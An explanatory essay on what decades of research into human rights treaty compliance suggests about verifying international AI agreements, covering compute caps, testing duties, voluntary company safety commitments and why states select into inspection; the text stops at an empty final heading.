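# What human rights treaty compliance research predicts about verifying AI agreements

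## Human rights treaties, AI agreements and the duties each imposes

Human rights treaties are agreements in which states promise one another to treat the people under their authority in certain ways, such as never torturing prisoners. Governments have negotiated the main ones through the United Nations since the 1960s, and almost every state has joined several. For more than twenty years, political scientists and lawyers have tested whether states keep these promises and which kinds of monitoring change their behavior.

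Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree to restrain their development of the most powerful AI systems. Each government would then need a way to tell whether the others were complying. The record of human rights treaties is relevant because it covers decades of promises about what happens inside a state's own borders.

### Compliance, effectiveness, monitoring and verification

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness means that the treaty changed the state's conduct from what it would otherwise have been. A state that has never tortured anyone complies with a torture ban from the day it joins, but the ban has not changed its conduct. If a state whose police torture a thousand prisoners a year joins, and the treaty reduces that number to four hundred, the state still violates the ban, but the treaty has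 been highly effective.

Researchers can observe compliance, at least in principle, but they have to estimate effectiveness because nobody sees what a state would have done without the treaty. Comparing members with non-members can mislead. If states with clean records are the most willing to join, members will torture less than non-members even where the treaty does nothing. This is called a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the states that join a treaty, or accept monitoring, already differ from those that do not.

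Monitoring means regularly gathering information, including parties' own reports, about whether the parties are keeping a treaty. Verification is narrower and means checking a party's claims against evidence that the party does not fully control. Suppose the torturing government reports that it has closed its secret interrogation centres. A committee that receives the report is monitoring, and it is also verifying if it compares the report with the testimony of former prisoners who now live abroad. Intrusive verification requires access to a state's sites, equipment, records or staff, as when an inspector turns up at a police station and asks to see the cells.

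### The human rights monitoring system

The UN system has five main parts:

- Nine core treaties set out the duties, and they cover racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, children, migrant workers, enforced disappearance and disability.
- A treaty body, which is a committee of independent experts, monitors each of these treaties through periodic review: the state reports, the committee questions it in public, and recommendations follow.
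- Optional complaint procedures let individuals bring a case before a committee, but only against a state that has separately accepted the procedure.
- In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), a procedure of the UN Human Rights Council, governments review every UN member's record in turn.
- Detention visits, under an optional protocol to the Convention against Torture, allow international experts and a national body in each participating state to enter prisons, police cells and similar places.

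Only the detention visits give outsiders routine access to a state's premises. The rest of the system relies on documents, testimony and public questioning. Civil society groups supply much of the independent evidence through shadow reports, which supplement or contradict the state's own reports. The UN committees cannot force a government to act on their findings. Some regional courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights, issue binding judgments, but only against states in their regional system.

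### Three kinds of duty in an AI agreement

Verifying an AI agreement could involve quite different tasks, depending on what the parties have promised. The clauses below are illustrative and not quoted from any draft.

A procedural duty requires a party to do something and document it. For example, an AI agreement might require each party to make its developers publish a safety plan before they train a model above a certain size, and to report serious incidents to the other parties within 72 hours. Human rights treaties contain many such duties, including the duty to submit periodic reports. It is easy to notice that a plan is missing but much harder to notice that it is false, because the information needed to check it is inside the company.

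A conduct duty concerns how developers behave internally. A party might promise that its developers will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it, and will protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The ban on torture is a clear human rights counterpart because it also governs behaviour that happens out of public view.

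Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that many would let test results decide whether a developer may continue with a model or release it. The tests are not yet good enough to support those decisions, a problem the torture ban does not have. Small changes in the wording of a test question can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can foresee every scenario in which a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

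An alarming test score does not prove danger either. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A state could therefore comply fully with a testing clause while its developers released a dangerous model or halted a harmless one. Some drafters respond by shifting the burden of proof to developers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would require developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe.

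A quantity limit caps or halts something countable, usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, a clause could forbid each party to allow any training run above 10²⁶ operations on its territory. Scholefield and colleagues explain that compute appeals to treaty drafters for two reasons. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. Compute also depends on physical chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and are easier for outsiders to detect and count than the quality of training data is to judge.

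Many thresholds for training computation trigger extra duties rather than prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act places such duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it lets developers build them. The thresholds in proposals for international agreements are mostly lower and vary by a factor of ten thousand. Miotti and Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ operations, the governance researcher Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would set a cap. It would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it for everyone above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

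A fixed compute cap also becomes less effective over time. Better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, so every party could stay under the cap while its models grew steadily more powerful. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold, and the compute-policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revision may be necessary every couple of months. A cap can also be too high to have any effect. If it exceeds the compute a country planned to use for any training run, the country will comply fully without changing its plans.

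Human rights law has few rules that resemble a quantity limit. The closest is perhaps the UN protocol abolishing the death penalty, which allows no peacetime executions, and each execution is a discrete event that can be counted. Most human rights duties require judgement, for example about whether treatment was degrading or a trial was fair, which is more like assessing whether a company tested its model properly than counting chips.

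### International AI instruments in December 2026

The first international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced it. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven other states signed it on 5 September 2024, according to a legal analysis on LexBlog. A signature alone does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The LexBlog analysis dates from the signing, so it does not show the current state of ratification. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps an up-to-date list.

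The convention's duties are mostly procedural. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that make the development and use of AI respect seven principles, among them transparency, accountability and reliability. An official explanatory report confirms that "maintain" covers laws a party already had, so a state can comply without changing anything. Parties must also ensure that risks are documented and require testing before a system's first use, but the testing duty applies only "where appropriate". The convention does not cover national defence.

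Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Unlike a UN treaty body, whose members are independent experts, the conference is made up of government representatives. Each party also designates a domestic oversight mechanism. According to LexBlog's analysis, enforcement against a party is a remote prospect, and the conference is likely to rely on public pressure instead.

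Besides this treaty, there are several voluntary texts: the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency; and a 2023 code of conduct for developers from the G7 governments. They set out principles or invite commitments, but none is legally binding on states. In 2025 the UN General Assembly added a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which has the power to conduct inspections. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China would like the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, while keeping up its separate talks with the United States.

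China and the United States held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, at a round in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A summit in Washington followed and ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The two governments instead issued parallel statements promising a further dialogue in the autumn and a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described China's one-page statement as light on details.

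The American and Chinese texts even use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), keeps to "AI". Berkowitz also notes a more practical gap: nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other. Until those terms are clear, neither government can be shown to have failed to report an incident.

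Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a new dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition".

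The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This commitment comes closest to a conduct duty, although it would fall on armed forces rather than developers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

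International caps on training compute exist only as proposals, as does the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend. Under their treaty, crossing a compute threshold would trigger an audit of a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

### How far the comparison carries

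Human rights treaties and AI agreements both require a state to police conduct on its own territory that it may wish to hide. A torturer may be a police officer whose minister prefers not to investigate, and an AI developer may be a company whose models the government relies on. In both cases, the government writes the report on its own compliance and has an interest in what it contains.

Violations of human rights treaties and AI agreements differ mainly in whom they harm. Torture mostly injures people inside the state that commits it and seldom harms other governments, whereas an AI violation could endanger them directly. Scholefield and colleagues argue for international agreements partly because AI harms cross borders and competition may lead states to neglect safety. This danger would give foreign governments a motive to monitor compliance and respond to violations, which they usually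 lack in human rights, and that should help an AI agreement. But the same competition also increases the reward for cheating and gives a state better grounds for refusing inspectors, who might take its technical secrets home.

No known study tests human rights monitoring on an AI agreement, and hardly any such agreements exist to test it on. Any lesson carried from one field to the other is therefore an inference. The difference between the fields most likely to make it wrong is that other countries have a stake in AI violations. The inference is fairly safe for duties such as filing a report on time, which are much the same in both fields. It is weakest for quantity limits, for which the human rights record offers so little precedent.

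## What ratifying a treaty does when nobody checks

A state ratifies a treaty when it formally agrees to be bound by it. Until the late 1990s, international lawyers mostly assumed that states complied with the human rights treaties they had ratified, even without inspectors. Hardly anyone had tested that assumption with data.

In 1999, the political scientist Linda Camp Keith tested whether ratifying a single human rights treaty changed how governments behaved, and found no effect. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, ran a similar test using records from 166 countries between 1960 and 1999. It covered a dozen treaties and optional clauses in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament.

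### Members and non-members compared

Nobody publishes a count of torture victims by country, so Hathaway had to build a measure. A researcher under her guidance read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 and gave each country a score for each year. A score of 1 meant no allegations of torture and, at most, isolated beatings by officers who were then disciplined. A score of 5 meant that torture was widespread or routine. A second researcher also scored a fifth of the data, and their scores were close.

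On this scale, parties to the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70, almost the same as the 2.76 average for other countries. The gap was wider for civil liberties. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on political freedoms and fair trials, averaged 3.77 on a scale where lower is better, while other countries averaged 4.66. But in the Americas, parties to the regional torture convention scored worse than countries that hadn't joined it, at 3.26 against 2.96.

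Some of the worst offenders had joined too. The Genocide Convention covered about half of the cases in which a country had no mass killing in a given year. It also covered 47% of those in which a government or warring faction killed between 64,000 and 128,000 people. (In between, the rate swung from 85% to under 10%.)

These averages describe compliance, not effectiveness, and a selection effect could distort them. Hathaway therefore compared each country's score with the score its circumstances predicted. In simplified form, her model was:

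underlying level of torture = a × (years since ratification) + b × (last year's score) + other influences + chance

The other influences included democracy, income, population, foreign aid, war and whether the regime was new. She also added a time trend and a separate term for each country to account for its permanent characteristics.

She estimated this with ordered probit, which suits scores that only rank countries. Moving from 1 to 2 on the torture scale need not be as big a change as moving from 4 to 5. The method assumes a continuous level of torture that nobody observes directly, and estimates the levels at which a country's score changes. A negative *a* means that countries do better than expected the longer they have belonged to the treaty, and a positive *a* means that they do worse.

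Controlling for last year's score matters a great deal because police forces that torture this year usually tortured last year. Without that control, a treaty's estimated effect, good or bad, could reflect habits that long predate it.

Hathaway found no treaty whose members reliably did better than expected. For most of the UN treaties, she could not distinguish the effect of joining from zero. Parties to the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture did worse than expected, though each result depended on whether she included a separate term for each country. Among the regional treaties, the Inter-American torture convention was associated with more torture with or without those terms. Two regional results were favourable, but they disappeared when she changed the model slightly.

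The findings that ratification does harm also depend on how ratification is measured. Hathaway counted the years since ratification, which gives a treaty more weight the longer a state has belonged. When she instead recorded only whether a state had ratified, the harmful effects of the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture lost their statistical significance, as did most of those for the regional treaties, though a new one appeared for the Covenant. Her evidence that ratification fails to help is therefore much stronger than her evidence that it does harm.

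Full democracies, the roughly 18% of the sample with the top score on a ten-point democracy scale, did somewhat better. Those that accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to a UN committee, had better civil liberties than expected, and those that joined a convention on women's political rights had more women in parliament. Joining the Genocide Convention was also associated with better conduct, in a slightly wider group of democracies. But full democracies that joined the Convention against Torture had worse torture scores than expected. Most of the good results also disappeared when Hathaway included countries scoring 6 or above.

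### Hathaway's own doubts

Hathaway did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. One possibility she raised is measurement error. If a government that ratifies also opens up to journalists and campaigners, outsiders will learn about more of its abuses, and its record will look worse when its conduct has not changed. She thought this unlikely to explain her results, partly because the State Department's reports seemed to go easier on a country just after it ratified. (Whether the abuse data can support such comparisons at all has since become a dispute of its own.)

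Hathaway was less able to dismiss selection. Suppose a government expects trouble, plans a crackdown, and ratifies a treaty beforehand to look respectable. Its torture score then rises after ratification, but the treaty didn't cause the rise. Controlling for income or war doesn't help if the researcher can't see the plan. The statistical remedy requires a factor that affects a country's human rights record and has no separate connection to its decision to ratify, and Hathaway could not find one.

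Her method would also miss some benefits. If a treaty changes what all governments regard as acceptable, non-members will improve along with members, and comparing them won't reveal the treaty's effect. The method would miss slow improvements too, because most of her analyses covered less than twenty years, and retraining a police force or replacing its commanders may take longer.

### The most repressive members

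*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) extended the test to 153 states between 1976 and 1999. It rated repression on a five-level scale covering political murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified. States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive than their previous record, income, population and level of democracy would predict. When tested separately, each of the six treaties was also associated with more repression, and the association was statistically significant for five.

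In one of their examples, Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had joined all six by 1992, but its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this pattern "radical decoupling", meaning that official policy and practice move in opposite directions. They left open whether ratification encourages repression or merely fails to stop governments that were already getting worse. Ratifications and recorded repression also both rose over these decades, so one could appear to drive the other. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui accounted for differences between calendar years, the estimated harm halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. As in Hathaway's study, the finding of no benefit is more robust than the finding of harm.

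*Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) found that ratifying the Covenant or the Convention against Torture had no effect on states that were already repressive when they ratified, even fifteen years later. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested for an effect at each year from one to fifteen, because a count of years since ratification assumes steady progress and reform might come unevenly. Earlier work had suggested that treaties help where a country has democratic institutions or strong civil society groups, but neither condition made the treaties effective in these states.

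The authors also estimated that the most violent governments, those at the top of the five-level scale, would improve about half the time, with or without a treaty. That rate is less hopeful than it sounds, because a state at the top of the scale cannot score any worse and the authors counted any drop on the scale as reform. Ratification did not detectably raise the odds of improvement, although the authors accept that it might have kept some governments from getting worse.

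Repressive governments were also as likely to join as others, and by 2003 nearly every state had ratified at least one of the two treaties. Membership was therefore almost useless for identifying which governments were torturing people.

### How joining could replace reform

Some governments that torture still promise not to. Hathaway's explanation starts from the fact that a treaty both sets a rule and lets a government announce where it stands. In a trade agreement, a government can't easily do the second without following the rule, because its partners notice violations and retaliate. Retaliating in kind makes no sense for human rights treaties, since no state will mistreat its own citizens to punish another government for mistreating theirs.

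She argues that joining carries little risk, because a government that ignores the treaty is unlikely to be exposed and even less likely to be punished. Outsiders can also see that a government has joined much more easily than they can see how its police treat prisoners. Foreign investors, donors and friendly governments often need something to show their own critics, and a ratification is enough. Because some members do keep the treaty and outsiders can't easily tell which ones, she argues, membership slightly improves every member's reputation.

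A government under pressure over torture can now respond in two ways. It can retrain its police, prosecute offenders and give up a practice it relies on, or it can ratify the treaty. If ratifying satisfies enough of its critics, the pressure drops and the difficult reforms come later or never. This can happen even when a foreign minister ratifies sincerely, because the interior ministry may then refuse to cooperate while the country still gets credit for ratifying.

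The account fits several of Hathaway's more surprising results. Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they sign anything, already prohibited torture and genocide. Joining the conventions against them therefore added little obligation but still earned approval. Neighbours in a regional organisation press each other harder to join, which may be why regional treaties performed so badly. Full democracies have courts and newspapers that can expose a false promise.

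However, Hathaway developed the explanation after seeing the results, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The explanation also depends on somebody rewarding states for ratifying, which she did not test.

### The search for rewards

Nielsen and Simmons (2014), in *Rewards for Ratification*, looked for those rewards. They studied ratification of the Covenant, the Convention against Torture, and the optional provision under each treaty that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. They matched the five years before each ratification and the six years starting with the year of ratification to a similar period in a country that had not ratified. They also controlled for actual human rights conduct, in case donors were rewarding real improvement.

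If donors reward ratification, aid should rise after a country ratifies. For three of the four instruments, the estimated gain was between $1.13 and $1.25 per person over six years, and for the fourth it was negative. None of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 16 of 448 alternative versions of the test supported a reward. Officials in Norway, a generous donor that has ratified more human rights treaties than any other country, told the researchers that ratification played no part in aid decisions. A former head of the German foreign ministry's human rights department said much the same.

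Trade agreements were the one exception. Ratifying the Covenant, or accepting individual complaints about torture, raised the chance of a new trade agreement with another member by about 2.5 percentage points over six years, but the amount of trade did not change. If anything, investment treaties became less likely after a state ratified the Covenant, which no theory had predicted.

The study then searched more than 34,000 European Union press releases and 3,600 State Department briefings for praise, and checked whether the human rights group Amnesty International criticised countries less after they ratified. Overall, it found almost no evidence of rewards of either sort.

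This weakens Hathaway's explanation but doesn't quite refute it. The aid result is less precise than it first appears, because the study could not rule out a gain of $1.25 per head, about a sixth of the $7.40 per head that a single donor gave on average over six years. A few governments may also have struck important bargains that the average hides. Others might ratify in the mistaken hope of a reward, though Nielsen and Simmons reasonably reply that governments would have noticed by now if none ever came. In any case, their finding concerns why states join, so it doesn't affect the evidence that joining, by itself, did not improve conduct.

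### Reasons closer to home

If foreigners don't reward ratification, governments may have domestic reasons for it. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties torture more than those with one party or none. He argues that few people dare to defy a dictator with total control, whereas more people test the limits of a regime that tolerates some opposition, and some are tortured for it. Opposition parties also press for concessions, and joining the Convention against Torture is a fairly easy one to grant, so the dictatorships that torture more are also more likely to join.

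James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, offer a darker explanation. The convention makes it easier to prosecute a torturer who has lost power. A dictator who signs it and keeps torturing therefore faces more danger if he loses power. His opponents can see that he will do almost anything to keep it, and some will give up. Consistent with this, Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments that signed stayed in office longer and met less opposition.

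In Vreeland's account, the dictator joins the convention to placate his opponents, while in Hollyer and Rosendorff's he joins to frighten them. In both, governments that torture heavily are more likely to join, which is the kind of selection effect Hathaway could not rule out. That effect could produce her worst results even if the convention influenced no one.

### Who accepts extra scrutiny

Some human rights treaties offer members optional extra scrutiny. For example, states that accept Article 21 of the Convention against Torture can file complaints about one another with the convention's committee of experts. In Hathaway's data, 45 countries had accepted the article, and almost all of them accepted individual complaints in the same year.

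The table covers countries scoring 6 to 10 for democracy and pools the years 1985 to 1998. It shows how many had joined the convention at each level of torture, and how many had accepted the complaint clause.

| Torture score | Party to the convention | Accepted state complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most) | 51% | 2% |

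How much a country tortured had almost no connection with whether it joined the convention, but a very strong connection with whether it accepted the clause. Yet the clause provided only weak scrutiny. No state had used its complaint procedure when Hathaway wrote, and the procedure gave nobody access to a prison. The possibility of a complaint seems to have been enough to deter the worst offenders from accepting the clause.

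Countries that had accepted the clause averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, against 2.85 for the rest, a far bigger gap than for the convention itself. But the advantage disappeared once Hathaway controlled for countries' circumstances and past record. The countries that accepted the clause already tortured less, so the gap doesn't prove that scrutiny works.

A made-up example shows why an optional clause sorts states in this way. Suppose any government that accepts inspections gains 3 points of goodwill. A government that doesn't torture prisoners loses 1 point in inconvenience, so it accepts. A government that does would lose 10 points when inspectors published their findings, so it refuses. The inspectors then visit only prisons where no one is tortured. Both governments still join the main treaty, because neither loses points by doing so.

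If inspection were compulsory, the torturing government would have to accept inspectors or stay out of the treaty. Membership is worth only 3 points to it, so it would stay out, and its prisons might not change. It would join only if membership were worth more than 10 points. Hathaway suggested making states prove a decent record before they join, or putting new members on probation, but warned that stricter terms might drive governments out of the system.

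The strength of the pattern depends on how countries are ranked. Among the same group of democracies, acceptance of the Covenant's complaint procedure fell from 53% of those with the strongest civil liberties to 6% of those at the second-weakest level, the lowest with enough cases to count. It fell much less when Hathaway ranked countries by the fairness of their trials, from 63% to 53%. The table also doesn't show why torturing states refused. Fear of exposure is the obvious reason, but they may also have had weaker legal systems or been in regions where few neighbours had accepted.

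### Voluntary AI commitments

In AI, the closest thing to ratification without checking is a set of public promises that AI companies have made at the request of governments. Applying the human rights findings to these promises is an inference, and it could easily be wrong because customers and employees can leave a company that breaks its promises, while people in a police cell cannot leave.

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, with no inspector to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. They promised, among other things, to have people probe their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. Later rounds brought the total to sixteen companies.

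*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Scores for protecting model weights were among the worst, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

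A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company was guarding its weights, not that the weights were unguarded. Some firms may have excellent security but keep the details private so that thieves can't use them. Secrecy may therefore make good companies look bad, whereas Hathaway worried that openness would do this to good states. Companies that kept this promise and companies that ignored it can all say that they signed, and the public can't tell them apart.

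The companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

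By late 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified what would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

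The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had signed, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke two-thirds of its promise. The study also graded only what companies wrote, so the scores don't show whether they followed their own frameworks. Still, the results resemble the human rights record in one respect. Most signers met the procedural duty to publish something, but they did much less well on substance.

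Neither study can show whether signing changed anything. Both measure something close to compliance, but neither compares signers with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own behavior before signing. OpenAI brought in outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so it could receive full marks for a practice it had adopted before signing.

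Ten countries and the European Union also signed a declaration at Seoul in favour of cooperation on AI safety. That declaration and the American and Chinese statements of September 2026 are vaguer than what the companies signed, so even writing a scoring guide for them would be hard. Hathaway's findings suggest treating such statements as evidence of what a government wants others to think, and looking elsewhere for evidence of what its laboratories are doing.

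Negotiators who can't agree on inspections will be tempted to put them in a separate protocol for willing states. If AI follows the pattern of the torture convention, the states that sign the protocol will be those with the least to hide. The treaty would still have many members, but inspectors would visit data centres that nobody was worried about. This would be especially damaging for a limit on training compute, because a single large violator outside the protocol could defeat the purpose of the limit.

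AI agreements might turn out differently. An honest state might refuse inspectors to protect its secrets, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than it is for torture. Other governments might also push harder for acceptance. They gained little by pressing a torturer to accept Article 21, but they might offer a good deal to get inspectors into a rival's data centres. For instance, they might give access to advanced chips only to states that let inspectors in. In the earlier example, acceptance would then be worth more than 3 points. Whether it could be worth more than 10 to a state that meant to cheat would depend on how much that state expected to gain from cheating.

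## Why studies of the same treaties disagree

Later researchers who studied the same treaties as Hathaway often got different results. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), combined statistics with case studies and concluded that ratifying a treaty improves a country's practices on average, including its treatment of detainees. Reinbold (2019), in *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, reviewed about twenty years of such research and found that most studies reported no significant effect, while the rest reported harm almost as often as benefit. Results also varied by treaty, with researchers generally finding benefits from the convention on discrimination against women, no effect from the Covenant, and harm from the Convention against Torture.

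The studies disagree partly because abuse is hard to measure, and partly because researchers have to decide what to compare a ratifying state with.

### Recorded abuse and actual abuse

Most researchers, including Hathaway, score countries from monitors' annual reports, usually those of the US State Department or Amnesty International. They have little choice because, as an essay on the website openDemocracy points out, nobody can observe the true number of violations. But the scores reflect only the abuse that the monitors found out about.

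Suppose a country's police commit 100 acts of torture in a year, and monitors detect and record 30% of them, or 30 acts. Ten years later the police commit 80 acts, but monitors detect and record 60% of them, or 48. Recorded torture has risen by 60% even though actual torture has fallen by 20%. Recorded torture would have fallen only if monitors had detected less than 37.5% of the later acts.

If monitors become twice as likely to detect abuses everywhere, recorded abuses rise for treaty members and non-members alike, and a researcher can still compare the two groups within a single year. But detection may rise faster in countries that ratify, which would distort the comparison. Pooling many years also distorts it, because states join these treaties and almost never leave, so most observations of members come from later years, when monitors were catching more.

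### Goodman and Jinks's criticism

In *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003), the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued that greater openness may have made some countries' records look worse, a possibility Hathaway had thought unlikely. They also doubted that change should be measured from the date of ratification. A state may start amending its laws before it ratifies and continue for years afterwards, so comparing its conduct before and after that date could miss much of the treaty's effect.

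Hathaway replied in the same issue of the *European Journal of International Law*, but part of her defence was already in her original article. There she had checked her results against more than one source of data, and had accepted that a treaty might give campaigners a public promise to cite for years and that good and bad effects might cancel out.

Cross-checking the sources helps less than it seems to, because they aren't independent. Amnesty and the State Department both rely on other campaign groups for information, so when more groups start work in a country, both are likely to record more abuse.

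The measurement problem mainly threatens Hathaway's estimates of effectiveness. Her evidence on compliance is harder to dispute, because poor detection can make torture look rarer than it is, but not more common. Hathaway (2003) could name Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey as parties to the Convention against Torture whose severe abuses were well documented.

### A changing standard of accountability

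The political scientist Christopher Fariss tried to correct the scores. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014), he argues that monitors have grown stricter. They look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. He calls this a changing standard of accountability.

Amnesty began by campaigning for political prisoners. State agents in Guatemala were abducting and secretly killing opponents in the 1960s, but Amnesty didn't document the practice until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously put in a less serious category.

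The State Department's reports have also become much longer. Its section on torture in Guatemala had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. A widely used dataset scored torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have increased again, or the State Department may have learned more about it. Nobody revises the old reports when new evidence appears, so we can't tell which from the scores alone.

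Fariss used a latent variable model, which combines several imperfect measures to estimate something that can't be observed directly. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. If the questions get harder every year, average marks can stay flat even as pupils improve.

On a scale where low scores mean more abuse, the model in simple form is:

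chance of scoring k or lower = F(threshold for k that year − weight × true protection)

The threshold represents how strict the source is, and the weight represents how closely its scores follow true protection. The function F turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a source has a weight of 1, a country's true protection is 0, and the threshold for "frequent torture" is −1. The country then has a 27% chance of getting that score. If protection improves to 1 while the threshold rises to 0, the threshold minus protection is still −1, so the chance stays at 27% and the score doesn't reflect the improvement.

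Earlier measures used constant thresholds. Fariss let them change from year to year for eight measures based on monitors' reports, including Hathaway's torture scale. He kept them fixed for five records of extreme violence, such as genocides and political executions, because massacres are harder to hide than beatings and the researchers who compile these records correct old entries when new evidence emerges. These records serve as the model's baseline. If massacres become rarer while torture scores stay flat, the model estimates that protection has improved and that monitors have become stricter about torture.

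In the resulting scores, which cover 1949 to 2010, average protection worsened until the late 1970s and then improved. The version with moving thresholds fit the data better than the version with fixed ones, on a measure that penalises complicated models. Its value was 53,706, against 55,027 for the fixed version, and lower is better. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as substantial.

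Standards tightened in six of the eight measures. The exceptions were a torture dataset that covered only 1995 to 2005 and a measure of political imprisonment, which Amnesty had watched closely from the start. Fariss found the exceptions reassuring because they suggest that the model doesn't automatically produce a trend.

With the corrected scores, Fariss also found a positive relationship between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for human rights, reversing the earlier findings of harm.

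### The weight given to massacres

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, object that the corrected scores depend heavily on rare mass killings and give little weight to torture and political imprisonment, which are far more common. (David Cingranelli helped create the dataset that supplied four of the eight measures.)

In *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov ran the analysis on the five records of extreme violence alone and found much the same trends. The trends were also similar when they kept those five records and replaced all the data on lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers, so the trends can't contain much information about torture. When they relaxed some of the model's assumptions, the estimated improvement in human rights practices disappeared.

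Fariss had anticipated part of the objection by estimating other versions of the model, in which one kind of abuse could be related more directly to another. The upward trend remained. In a later reply, he argued that his critics had looked for the changing standard in how academics score published reports, when he was concerned with how monitors write them.

The reply is persuasive about the reports, and the Guatemalan word counts support it, but it doesn't show that massacres are a reliable indicator of torture. A government might stop killing its opponents and start torturing them instead, and a model that relies on killings could score this as an improvement. The corrected scores are therefore better evidence that mass killing has declined since the 1970s than that police now beat fewer prisoners.

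### Improvement that began before ratification

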